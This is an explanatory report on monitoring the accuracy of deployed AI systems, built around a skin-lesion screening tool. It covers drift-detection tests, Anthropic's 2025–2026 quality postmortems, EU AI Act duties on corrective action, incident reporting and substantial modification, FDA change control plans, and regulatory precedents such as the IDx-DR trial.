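The new test did well considering how poor the error estimators were. In the experiment with artificial changes, they explained only 10–26% of the variation in the errors. But on the more realistic census data, the test missed half of the harmful changes. The limit on false alarms also depends on the assumption that cases wrongly marked as errors don't become more common after release, which the company can't check without labels.

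In a test set of 1,300 melanomas, the skin tool misses about 100, so the estimator would have to learn what a missed melanoma looks like from those examples.

A safer approach uses a second model's guesses but corrects them with a few real labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the sequential test with prediction-powered inference, the method used earlier to correct an AI grader. The limit on false alarms holds however poor the second model is. In one experiment, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled at each step. Its error rate passed the allowed level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, a method using only labels raised one at about step 800, and a method without labels never raised one.

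When the researchers monitored a language model that answered questions, the alarm came at about step 500 instead of 530, and earlier still with a better second model. The gains are modest, and the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, a far looser limit than 5%. The skin tool's maker would still have to run its audit, because biopsies of flagged lesions aren't a random sample, but the audit might need fewer examinations.

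### Finding the cause as well

An alarm is more useful if it also indicates what has changed. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that tries to separate changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. It ranks the error of each new prediction among the errors on older cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the monitor treats a departure from that pattern as evidence of change. When the inputs change, it reweights the older cases to resemble the new ones, so a mild change doesn't set off the alarm.

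A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If both monitors raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work. If only the main monitor does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. For the skin tool, alarms from both would suggest a new camera or new kinds of patient, while an alarm from the main monitor alone would suggest a new diagnostic standard.

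Prinster and colleagues changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in three datasets and counted how many cases passed before each method raised an alarm. They compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, both with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. They also compared versions that restart regularly and limit only the average frequency of false alarms.

| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH, restarting | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarting |
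|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast under the strict limit, but the difference in speed was much smaller between the restarting versions. The same monitor without reweighting was about as fast, so the speed doesn't come from the reweighting, which instead reduces unnecessary alarms. On the medical spending data, the prediction intervals had become more reliable after a mild change in the inputs. The ordinary monitor still raised an alarm, while WATCH did not.

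The older test has an advantage for a legal accuracy requirement because it checks whether errors have risen above a stated limit. WATCH checks whether the data still fit the old pattern, so it could also raise an alarm after an improvement. It needs a label for each case it ranks. So few of the lesions are melanomas that a monitor ranking all the lesions together would barely react to a fall in sensitivity. The skin tool's maker would have to run WATCH on melanomas alone, and at 20 a week, even 116 cases would take almost six weeks.

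### What practitioners told NIST

Few organisations have settled how to measure accuracy after release, judging by the NIST report by Rao and colleagues. The report draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants. One of its six categories of monitoring, functionality, covers whether a system continues to work as intended. Participants seemed more concerned with how to measure functionality than with what to measure.

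They asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. One paper in the review describes labels after release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Some measurements also require tracking over long periods, which adds to the cost. Several participants said thorough monitoring is expensive, and some said organisations may avoid it for that reason.

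They also did not agree on how often to measure. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The skin tool's maker can partly answer that by calculation. The clinics see 20 melanomas a week, which is too few to make hourly sensitivity checks useful, but it makes sense to check for black photographs every hour. The maker can use the release test as its baseline and take at least one threshold from the declared minimums.

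Asking users for feedback can't easily replace labels. One participant warned that people either ignore automatic surveys or answer only when they are unhappy. Others worried about privacy, because monitoring can require staff to read what users have written.

Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not test monitoring methods or count how many organisations have each problem. They focused on generative AI, such as chatbots, where correct answers are often harder to define than for a skin lesion.

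### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models. The models hadn't changed, so repeating the original release tests on a correctly configured server would not have revealed the faults.

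| Fault | Began | Fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers configured for very long texts | 5 August | 4–16 September | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Wrong server settings | 25 August | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| An update exposed a fault in a compiler, which translates code for the chips | 25–26 August | 4–12 September | The model sometimes lost the most likely next word |

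The first fault, which sent some requests to the wrong type of server, lasted the longest. Anthropic was still repairing it on Amazon's cloud service when it published its account. The fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had problems throughout while others noticed nothing.

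Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and had released changes to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these checks failed. The evaluations were noisy, and they missed the decline that users saw because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. Staff also didn't immediately connect the increase in complaints on 29 August with that day's change. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

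A fault that affects few requests also barely changes average accuracy. Suppose a normal server answers 90% of questions correctly and a misconfigured one 60%. If 0.8% of requests go to the misconfigured server, overall accuracy falls by 0.24 percentage points. Anthropic would have needed about 97,000 graded answers for an 80% chance of noticing that drop, compared with about 270 when 16% of requests were affected. If it had graded a few dozen answers from each type of server, it would probably have found the fault at once. The skin tool's maker should likewise compare accuracy across clinics, cameras and software versions, as far as the small number of melanoma cases allows.

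In response, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working installations from broken ones, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. It also began testing for unexpected characters before each release and planned better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It asked users to keep reporting problems because their examples had helped it isolate the faults.

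### Later complaints about coding assistants

The same kind of problem returned in spring 2026, when users complained that Claude Code had become worse. The prompt instruction that Anthropic withdrew that April was one of three causes. Another was a bug in a change made on 26 March. The change was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but it kept deleting it at every later step, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. The bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

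The remaining cause was Anthropic's decision on 4 March to reduce how much Claude Code reasons by default, because long reasoning could make the program seem frozen. In this case, Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks, along with much faster answers, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the decline. It reversed the change on 7 April after users objected to the tradeoff.

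Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code. It will also run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and more gradually release any change that might reduce quality.

InfoQ (2026) reported that one user, Stella Laurenzo, measured the decline by analysing 6,852 files of recorded Claude Code sessions, which included 234,760 tool uses. Laurenzo found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before investigating the problem and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but it describes closely matching symptoms. A deployer that keeps detailed logs can therefore find a change that the provider's tests missed, although Laurenzo's figures measure how Claude worked, not how often its code was correct.

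OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex, its coding assistant, had deteriorated. Tibo (2025) writes in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found no "conclusive large issue" that would explain a steady decline. It did find several smaller problems, along with gradual changes in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged. Complaints can show a company where to look, but it can't calculate an error rate from them, because satisfied users rarely write in. To know whether accuracy has fallen, the company needs a graded random sample of ordinary use from before the complaints began.

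## What follows when accuracy falls or the system is changed?

When monitoring suggests that the skin tool has become less accurate, the company that makes it has to choose between investigating further, limiting the tool's use and switching it off. The company should set the rules for this choice before release, because afterwards staff who hope the bad figures are a coincidence can easily find a reason to wait for another month of data.

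### An action plan

An action plan specifies what triggers each response. Responses that would do less harm if they proved unnecessary should require less evidence. An unnecessary investigation takes up some of the dermatologists' time, while withdrawing the system unnecessarily can leave patients with worse detection.

Suppose dermatologists examine every unflagged lesion for six weeks after each update, as suggested earlier. The clinics see about 120 melanomas in that time, and a tool with 92% sensitivity misses about ten. The plan could look like this:

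| Response | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 13 or more misses among 120 melanomas, or a drift alarm | Dermatologists review recent cases and keep examining all unflagged lesions for another six weeks |
| Restrict | The company traces the misses to one clinic, camera or group of patients | The clinics stop using the tool there, and a dermatologist sees every lesion |
| Roll back | 18 or more misses, and the previous version would have missed clearly fewer | The company restores the previous version everywhere |
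| Withdraw | 18 or more misses, and the previous version is no better | The company disables the tool |

With 12 missed melanomas, measured sensitivity would be exactly 90%, the declared minimum, and a thirteenth miss would take it below that. With 18 misses, sensitivity would be 85%, the same as the clinicians' in the earlier comparison. The tool would then find no more melanomas than the clinicians and raise twice as many false alarms.

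If true sensitivity is still 92%, the company will investigate unnecessarily after about one update in six, but will reach 18 misses after fewer than one in 100. If sensitivity has dropped to 85%, the company will reach 13 misses more than nine times in ten, but 18 only about half the time. The second six weeks of examinations are meant to catch the remaining cases.

A rollback helps only if the update caused the problem. If the clinics have bought new cameras, the previous version will probably fail on the new photographs too. The company can check this within a day by running the previous version on the same 120 melanomas.

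The sensitivity at which a clinic should withdraw the tool depends on what would replace it. If a dermatologist sees every patient and the tool only orders the queue, a sensitivity of 75% puts 15 of 20 melanomas near the front, compared with about four if patients are seen in order of arrival. Switching the tool off would make those patients wait longer. But if the clinic sends unflagged patients home, a sensitivity of 85% is a good reason to stop using the tool.

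### Corrective action

The company's own plan can't be more lenient than the law. If a provider considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system does not conform to the AI Act, Article 20 requires the provider to immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority.

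"Reason to consider" requires less than proof. With 18 misses among 120 melanomas, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 77.5% to 90.3%. That includes the declared 90%, so the result doesn't prove a shortfall, but a company with that result would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect a problem.

The company could make the tool conform to its instructions by changing them to "sensitivity at least 80%". This would correct a false statement and give clinics the accurate figure they need while the company works on a repair, but it would not show that 80% is an appropriate level.

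Under Article 26(5), the clinic, as the deployer, must suspend use and report a risk even if the provider has not acted. It must also report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the clinic.

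### When a fall in accuracy is a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the draft guidance, a system malfunctions if it fails to maintain the performance stated in its technical documentation. A breach of declared accuracy is therefore a malfunction, but it becomes a serious incident only if harm follows. Harm can also follow when the system works as declared, because the draft counts individual misclassifications as incidents or malfunctions too. Applied to the skin tool, the general definition gives these results:

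| Event | Below the declared level? | Serious incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls to 85%, but second examinations find every missed melanoma in time | Yes | No |
| Sensitivity falls to 85%, and one missed melanoma spreads before anyone finds it | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity is 92%, and a patient dies after the tool misses a melanoma | No | Probably |
| Specificity falls to 70%, and more healthy patients have appointments they didn't need | Yes | No, unless the longer queue seriously harms someone |

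The third case depends on causation. Under the draft, the test is whether the harm would have occurred without the incident. In one of its examples, an AI system rates a patient as low risk, so the doctor overlooks a condition they would otherwise have found easily. In the third case, the tool's error didn't cause the death if a doctor would also have missed the melanoma or if earlier treatment would not have helped.

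On this reading, a tool that meets its declaration could still lead to regular reports, since at 92% sensitivity it misses about 83 melanomas a year. A good average doesn't exempt a company from reporting a death.

Under Article 73(10), however, makers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental-rights rules to the AI authorities and report other serious incidents under medical-device law. That law counts any "deterioration in the characteristics or performance" of a device as an incident, and an incident is serious if it might have led to death or serious harm. The skin tool's maker could therefore have to report the first case in the table, even though nobody was hurt.

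The skin tool could also fall under the AI Act's own reporting duty if its errors were concentrated in one ethnic group. The draft would limit reports about fundamental rights to cases of significant, large-scale interference, and gives the example of a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. A tool that finds 95% of melanomas on light skin and 65% on dark skin might meet that threshold, although the draft has no example of unequal accuracy in medicine.

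The provider must report a serious incident immediately, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report if it needs more time to investigate.

A quick repair can destroy evidence of what went wrong. Article 73(6) requires the provider to inform the authorities before it alters the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. According to the draft, such alterations can include software updates and changes to settings or log files. Medical-device law has a similar rule. The skin tool's maker should therefore keep an exact copy of the faulty version, its settings and the photographs it processed, and tell the authority before it rolls back, all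 of which it can do on the same day.

### A retrained model is a new candidate

The lasting repair is often to retrain the model on newer photographs. Retraining can change the score of every lesion, even if the company uses the same code and the same kind of data. Version 2 of the skin tool gained sensitivity overall but lost eight points in one group, which nobody could have known without testing it. The old decision cut-off may also flag a different share of lesions when applied to the new scores. The retrained model therefore has to pass the whole gate, even if the company made it to fix an urgent fault.

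A better model can also disrupt other systems that use its output. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a hospital where one AI system rates the risk of an operation and another monitors patients afterwards, using that rating to set the sensitivity of its alarms. After an update makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients, the second system receives inputs unlike those its maker tested it on, and its alarms may become less reliable even though the system itself has not changed. A provider that knows of such connections should include the connected systems in its tests.

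### Feedback loops

Retraining data can be misleading if the system helped to produce them. Suppose the clinics examine only flagged lesions and record all others as harmless. Each week they see 32 pale lesions that the tool cannot tell apart, two of which are melanomas. The tool flags 16 of them, including one melanoma, so the other melanoma is recorded as harmless.

The true share of melanomas among pale lesions is 2/32, or 6.3%, so a calibrated tool with a cut-off of 5% should flag every pale lesion. But the clinics' records include only one of the two melanomas, which makes the share 3.1%. A model retrained on these records scores pale lesions below the cut-off and stops flagging them. It then misses 2.6 melanomas a week instead of 1.6, and sensitivity falls from 92% to 87%. The next year's records contain no pale melanomas.

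The clinics would not see this in their figures, because sensitivity calculated only from flagged lesions is always 100%. False alarms would also fall by 15 a week, so the update would look like an improvement.

The random audit of unflagged lesions can prevent this. If dermatologists examine a tenth of them and the company gives each audited lesion ten times the weight in training, the share of melanomas among pale lesions returns to 6.3% on average. The gate also needs test photographs whose diagnoses did not depend on the tool's answers.

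Treatment can create a similar loop. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the hospital's records show a false alarm. A model retrained on those records learns not to warn about such patients.

Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. They must also take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. This rule arguably doesn't apply to the skin tool, which doesn't learn between releases. Its maker would still have a general duty to achieve appropriate accuracy, and the tool would still miss the pale melanomas.

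### Planned changes under the AI Act

A retrained version that passes the gate may still need a new conformity assessment, which Article 43(4) requires after every substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change made after release is a substantial modification if two things are true:

- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose.

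The first condition allows a provider to have changes assessed in advance. Article 43(4) confirms that changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them beforehand and described them in the technical documentation. The skin tool's maker would have to rely on the general definition, which also does not count planned changes as substantial.

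The maker could, for example, plan to retrain the tool every year on photographs from the same clinics and to adjust the cut-off within the range of 4% to 6%, provided that each new version passes the gate. Using the tool to send patients home, instead of to set the order of the queue, would change its intended purpose and require a new assessment.

CERRE gives two harder examples, both involving a tool that ranks job applicants. In one, an employer retrains the tool regularly on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. In the other, the employer uses the vendor's settings page to lower the score needed for the shortlist, which may change the risks even though the code stays the same. The plan could cover both changes if the vendor had anticipated them. If it doesn't and the change is substantial, Article 25(1)(b) makes the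 employer the provider, with all of a provider's duties. A clinic that lowered the skin tool's cut-off to 1% could be in the same position, so the maker should let clinics choose only among cut-offs it has tested.

The Commission's guide to EU product rules, which CERRE uses as a model for the AI Act, says that when a modified product needs a new assessment, the manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that have not changed. After retraining, the skin tool's maker would have to repeat its accuracy tests, but probably not its tests of the screen layout.

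Releasing a substantial modification in stages is awkward because even a 5% release exposes real patients to the new version. CERRE notes that comparing two versions within a live service might count either as testing or as deploying the modified system. Article 60 allows testing in real-world conditions, with a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. The European Union's 2026 amending regulation extended this option to products such as medical devices.

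Small updates can also add up to a large change, even if none is substantial alone. CERRE suggests that providers could periodically reassess the combined effect of their updates, but warns that this would add to their costs. Reassessing accuracy would cost little if a provider already compares each release with a fixed reference version. CERRE's paper had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification, though the views are the author's own.

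The Commission must publish guidelines on substantial modification. Its plans, reproduced in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, list them for 2026, but in June CERRE still described them as forthcoming. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems that the Commission published in May are no substitute. They came more than three months late and explain only which systems are high-risk, according to Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*.

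CERRE would like the missing guidelines to list which changes count and which do not, and possibly to set performance thresholds. Until the guidelines appear, a provider has a strong reason to plan for a broad range of changes, but a plan that permits almost any retraining leaves an assessor little to check.

### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the same idea, called the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to market a device, and the agency reviews both together. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new application for each one.

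A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises. For the skin tool, they might contain the following:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Yearly retraining on new photographs, support for new camera models |
| Methods to develop, validate and implement them | How the company collects and diagnoses photographs, the complete gate, the stages of release |
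| Assessment of their impact | The risk that a group loses sensitivity or a new camera hides melanomas, and how the gate limits each risk |

The second part turns the gate from an internal rule into one that a regulator has reviewed. If the company later relaxed its non-inferiority margin from one point to three so that a new version would pass, it would no longer be following its authorised plan.

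An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and noted in its 2021 action plan for AI in medical devices that the manufacturer had used a predetermined change control plan to incorporate future modifications.

The two regulatory regimes differ mainly in who reviews the plan. The FDA reviews every change control plan itself. Under the AI Act, an outside body will normally assess the skin tool because it is a medical device, but the makers of most systems listed in Annex III, such as recruitment tools, assess their own systems. These makers could write a plan that permits too much change, and nobody outside the company might read it until something goes wrong.

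The current American guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which the agency issued in August 2025 to replace the December 2024 version. It is final but applies only to devices with AI. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, finishing the equivalent guidance for medical devices in general is one of the FDA's priorities for 2026.

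Patryk Dabek and colleagues examined AI devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers had no change control plan, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers called this a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices.

The FDA can approve a manufacturer's next version of an AI device in advance, but it has not finished a framework for checking whether the current version is still accurate. In a request for comments, the FDA (2025) asked companies and the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect, assess and mitigate changes over time. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025, and Hogan Lovells still describes the resulting frameworks for evaluating real-world performance as "yet to come".

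### Models that belong to another company

All these plans assume that the provider decides when its system changes. That may not be true of the assistant that answers doctors' questions, because the skin tool's maker built it on another company's language model. If that company replaces the model, the assistant's answers change even though its maker has done nothing.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same tasks. In the paper's first edition, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98% to 2%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model that switched from usually guessing "prime" to usually guessing "not prime" would get this result without having lost any ability. When Chen and colleagues added numbers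 that weren't prime, accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed this partly to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked.

The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing also fell, from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The objection is right that the model could program as well as before, but a product that ran its code automatically would have broken when the model changed. A legal duty of accuracy concerns whether the whole system does its job, so a change in behaviour can breach it even if the model is no less capable.

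The usual protection is version pinning, which means requesting a fixed, dated version of the model instead of the latest one. The maker can then test a new version at the release gate before switching to it. However, suppliers eventually retire old versions. Pinning also wouldn't have protected customers from Anthropic's faults of August 2025, which came from changes to the systems running the models rather than to the models themselves. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers has more control, but it must find such faults itself.

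The maker can detect many unannounced changes by asking the assistant the same 200 questions every night. Suppose four answers normally differ in substance from the night before. If each answer varies independently, 12 or more would differ by chance less than once in three years, so that many would be good evidence of a change. This comparison doesn't require the correct answers, but the maker does need them to find out whether the assistant has become worse. When 12 or more answers differ, the maker should run the full release test again.

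Article 25(4) gives the maker a legal basis for asking the supplier to help. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. The European Union's amending regulation explicitly added suppliers of AI models to this rule. The rule exempts tools and components that a third party makes public under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose AI models. The Act doesn't mention version pinning, so the maker should ask for it in the contract. The maker should also ask for notice of each change, and access to the new version, early enough to run the gate before the change takes effect.

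A supplier may respond that its terms forbid high-risk uses. When someone else turns a company's AI system into a high-risk one, Article 25(2) excuses the company from helping the new provider if it had clearly ruled out such a change. CERRE points out that Article 25(4) has no such exception, so it is unclear whether a supplier can escape its duty under that paragraph in the same way. A maker that can't get an agreement should choose another model, because it remains responsible for the assistant's accuracy and would have no reliable way to prepare for updates.

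The supplier's update may be a substantial modification of the assistant, since the definition doesn't say who has to make the change. Read literally, Article 25(1)(b) could then make the supplier the provider of a medical product it has never seen. A court might well reject that result, so the maker would be unwise to rely on it. The maker would be safer including replacement of the underlying model among the planned changes in the first conformity assessment, on the condition that each new model passes the gate.

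## What proof of accuracy have regulators accepted or rejected?

No authority has enforced Article 15 yet, because it won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. But regulators have judged accuracy under other laws for years. The FDA has authorised AI systems that diagnose disease, and the EU has set minimum accuracy levels for some blood tests and measuring instruments. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against companies that advertised accuracy they couldn't prove.

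### The IDx-DR trial

In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, using photographs that ordinary staff take at a family doctor's practice. If it finds more than mild disease, the patient goes to an eye specialist. The damage can cause blindness. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations.

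*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial on which the FDA partly based its decision. The trial enrolled 900 people at ten US practices who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of the eye disease. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's answers. The majority grade counted as the correct diagnosis.

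IDx, which Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial. To limit the company's influence, an outside firm locked the software before the first patient arrived, did all maintenance and kept the results from IDx until the data were final. Nobody analysed the results early. The researchers had agreed on the design and targets with input from the FDA.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum that the trial tested against | 75% | 77.5% |
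| Goal | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% interval | 81.8–91.2% | 88.3–92.7% |

The trial did not prove that IDx-DR's sensitivity was above 85%, though a reader could easily think so because the paper's summary compares the results with the goals. The null hypothesis, which the data had to rule out, was a sensitivity below 75%. The researchers expected 85% when they calculated how many patients they needed. IDx-DR found 173 of 198 people with the disease, and a system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would do at least that well about one time in five. For specificity, the whole confidence interval lies above the goal, so the trial did prove that specificity exceeded it.

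Setting the minimum sensitivity at 75% made the trial practical. Telling a sensitivity of 85% from one of 75% takes 149 people with the disease, which is the minimum number the researchers planned for. Proving a sensitivity above 85% would have taken about 2,300 such people if the true figure was 87.2%. Even 75% is higher than the sensitivity eye specialists achieved in three earlier studies that used the same grading scale. The specialists examined patients directly and found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases.

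The FDA accepted a measured value above the goal together with proof of a lower minimum. A company that submits the same kind of evidence should say it has proved only the minimum.

### The patients without a result

The main figures leave out 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial's procedures. The Wisconsin centre had no completed grading for 40 of them, and the software rejected the other 33 people's photographs as not good enough. Almost half of the 73 had clouded lenses or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of the rest, so the excluded patients were harder to photograph than average.

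Abràmoff and colleagues tested how much the 40 could matter by assuming that the software was wrong about every one. This added 16 missed patients and lowered sensitivity to 80.7%. They give an interval of 76.7–84.2% for this worst case and conclude that it still rules out 75%. The margin was probably thinner, because the Wilson formula gives an interval that starts at 75.0% for 173 of 214 patients detected.

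The 33 patients with poor photographs included ten with the disease. If those ten also counted as missed, sensitivity would be 77% and the confidence interval would start at about 71%, so the trial would have failed. Counting them that way would be too harsh, because the software told staff that it couldn't give an answer, and a practice can send such patients to a specialist. But a regulator still needs to see the excluded cases, because they can affect whether a trial passes. This trial reported separately that the software could give a result for 96.1% of people.

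IDx-DR found 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight. Most of the 25 patients it missed therefore had a less advanced form, which is a less serious error because a later examination could still find the disease if they came back for one.

The trial provides weaker evidence about subgroups. Sensitivity didn't differ significantly by age, sex, race or ethnicity, but with 198 patients in all, only a large difference would have been significant.

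### From the laboratory to the practice

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had earlier achieved a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons. In the laboratory test, the experts graded the same images as the software, so it was not marked down for missing anything outside the frame. In the trial, the reference photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images. Experienced photographers took the reference photographs, while newly trained staff took the images for the software. The trial also took patients as they came, which left less room for selecting clear cases.

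A ten-point gap is far larger than most margins a release gate checks. It would take the skin tool from 92% to 82%, below the clinicians' 85%.

When the company, now called Digital Diagnostics, switched to a handheld camera that takes one image per eye instead of two, it ran a new trial. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the trial, which enrolled patients at eight practices between March and November 2023, again with FDA input on the endpoints. The company publicly registered those endpoints on 29 March, almost four weeks after enrolment began. The delay probably did no harm if nobody had seen any results, but registering them before the first patient enrolled would have removed the doubt. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a competing system,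 AEYE-DS, with over 1,200 patients, also judged against several experts at a reading centre.

### Numbers for blood tests

The FDA agreed on the targets for IDx-DR with one company, whereas the EU sets the same minimums for every manufacturer of some diagnostic tests. The European Commission can adopt these minimums, called "common specifications", if harmonised standards are missing or insufficient, or if public health requires it. A manufacturer must meet them or show that its own solution is at least as safe and performs at least as well.

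The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) has applied since July 2024 and covers tests for infections such as HIV and hepatitis. The smallest permitted samples and the results they must produce include:

| Test | Infected specimens | Must detect | Uninfected specimens | Minimum specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory HIV antibody test for first screening | 400 HIV-1 and 100 HIV-2 | All | 5,000 blood donors | 99.5% |
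| Rapid HIV antibody test | 400 HIV-1 and 100 HIV-2 | All | 1,000 blood donors | 99% |
| Rapid COVID-19 antigen test | 100 | More than 80% | 300 | More than 98% |

These rules apply the minimum to the measured score and don't require a confidence interval. A rapid COVID-19 test that finds 81 of 100 infections passes, although its true sensitivity could well be 73%. A test with a true sensitivity of 75% would pass about one time in ten. The HIV rule is much stricter in practice, because 500 detections without a miss put the upper bound on the miss rate at about 0.6%.

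Both readings of the AI Act's "probabilistic thresholds" have precedents. The IDx-DR trial had to show with high confidence that sensitivity was above a minimum, whereas the COVID-19 rule requires only a good enough score on a large enough sample.

The EU also controls what goes into the sample. The HIV specimens must include at least three of every available HIV-1 subtype and at least 40 that aren't subtype B. The blood donors must come from at least two centres, and the manufacturer must use consecutive donations without excluding first-time donors. The COVID-19 specimens must come from the first seven days of symptoms and have naturally occurring amounts of virus, so a manufacturer can't pick only patients with a lot of it. The maker of a skin tool would be making the same kind of selection if it filled its test set with obvious melanomas.

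Regulators can set a numerical minimum for these tests partly because a person either has the virus or doesn't, and a better laboratory method can usually determine which. Laboratories can also store specimens and run two tests on the same blood. Each minimum applies to one kind of test with a narrow purpose. The minimum is 100% for the HIV test and 80% for the rapid COVID-19 test, perhaps because a missed HIV infection in donated blood could infect the person who receives it, while someone with a negative rapid COVID-19 test can take another the next day.

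Even this regulation sets no percentage for specimens from the first weeks after infection, when the blood contains few antibodies and every test misses some cases. It requires only that sensitivity for these specimens "shall represent the state of the art", much as Recital 74 does for AI. Besides meeting the fixed minimum for other specimens, manufacturers must compare each new test directly with a state-of-the-art one.

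Two of the rules resemble AI developers' release gates and monitoring. For most first-line tests, the manufacturer must check each batch on at least 100 uninfected specimens before releasing it. Makers of COVID-19 tests that detect the virus's genetic material must regularly compare the sequences their test targets with new entries in genetic databases, because a mutation could make the test miss a new variant. They can find such a mutation before any patient gets a wrong result, but nobody has a comparable database of everything that could cause a skin tool to make errors.

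### Error limits for meters

The European Commission's text of Recital 74 mentions another model, legal metrology, which is the law on measuring instruments used in trade. The European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) sets a maximum permissible error for each type of instrument. A water meter at normal flow may be off by up to 2% in either direction for cold water and 3% for water above 30°C. At very low flow, the limit is 5%.

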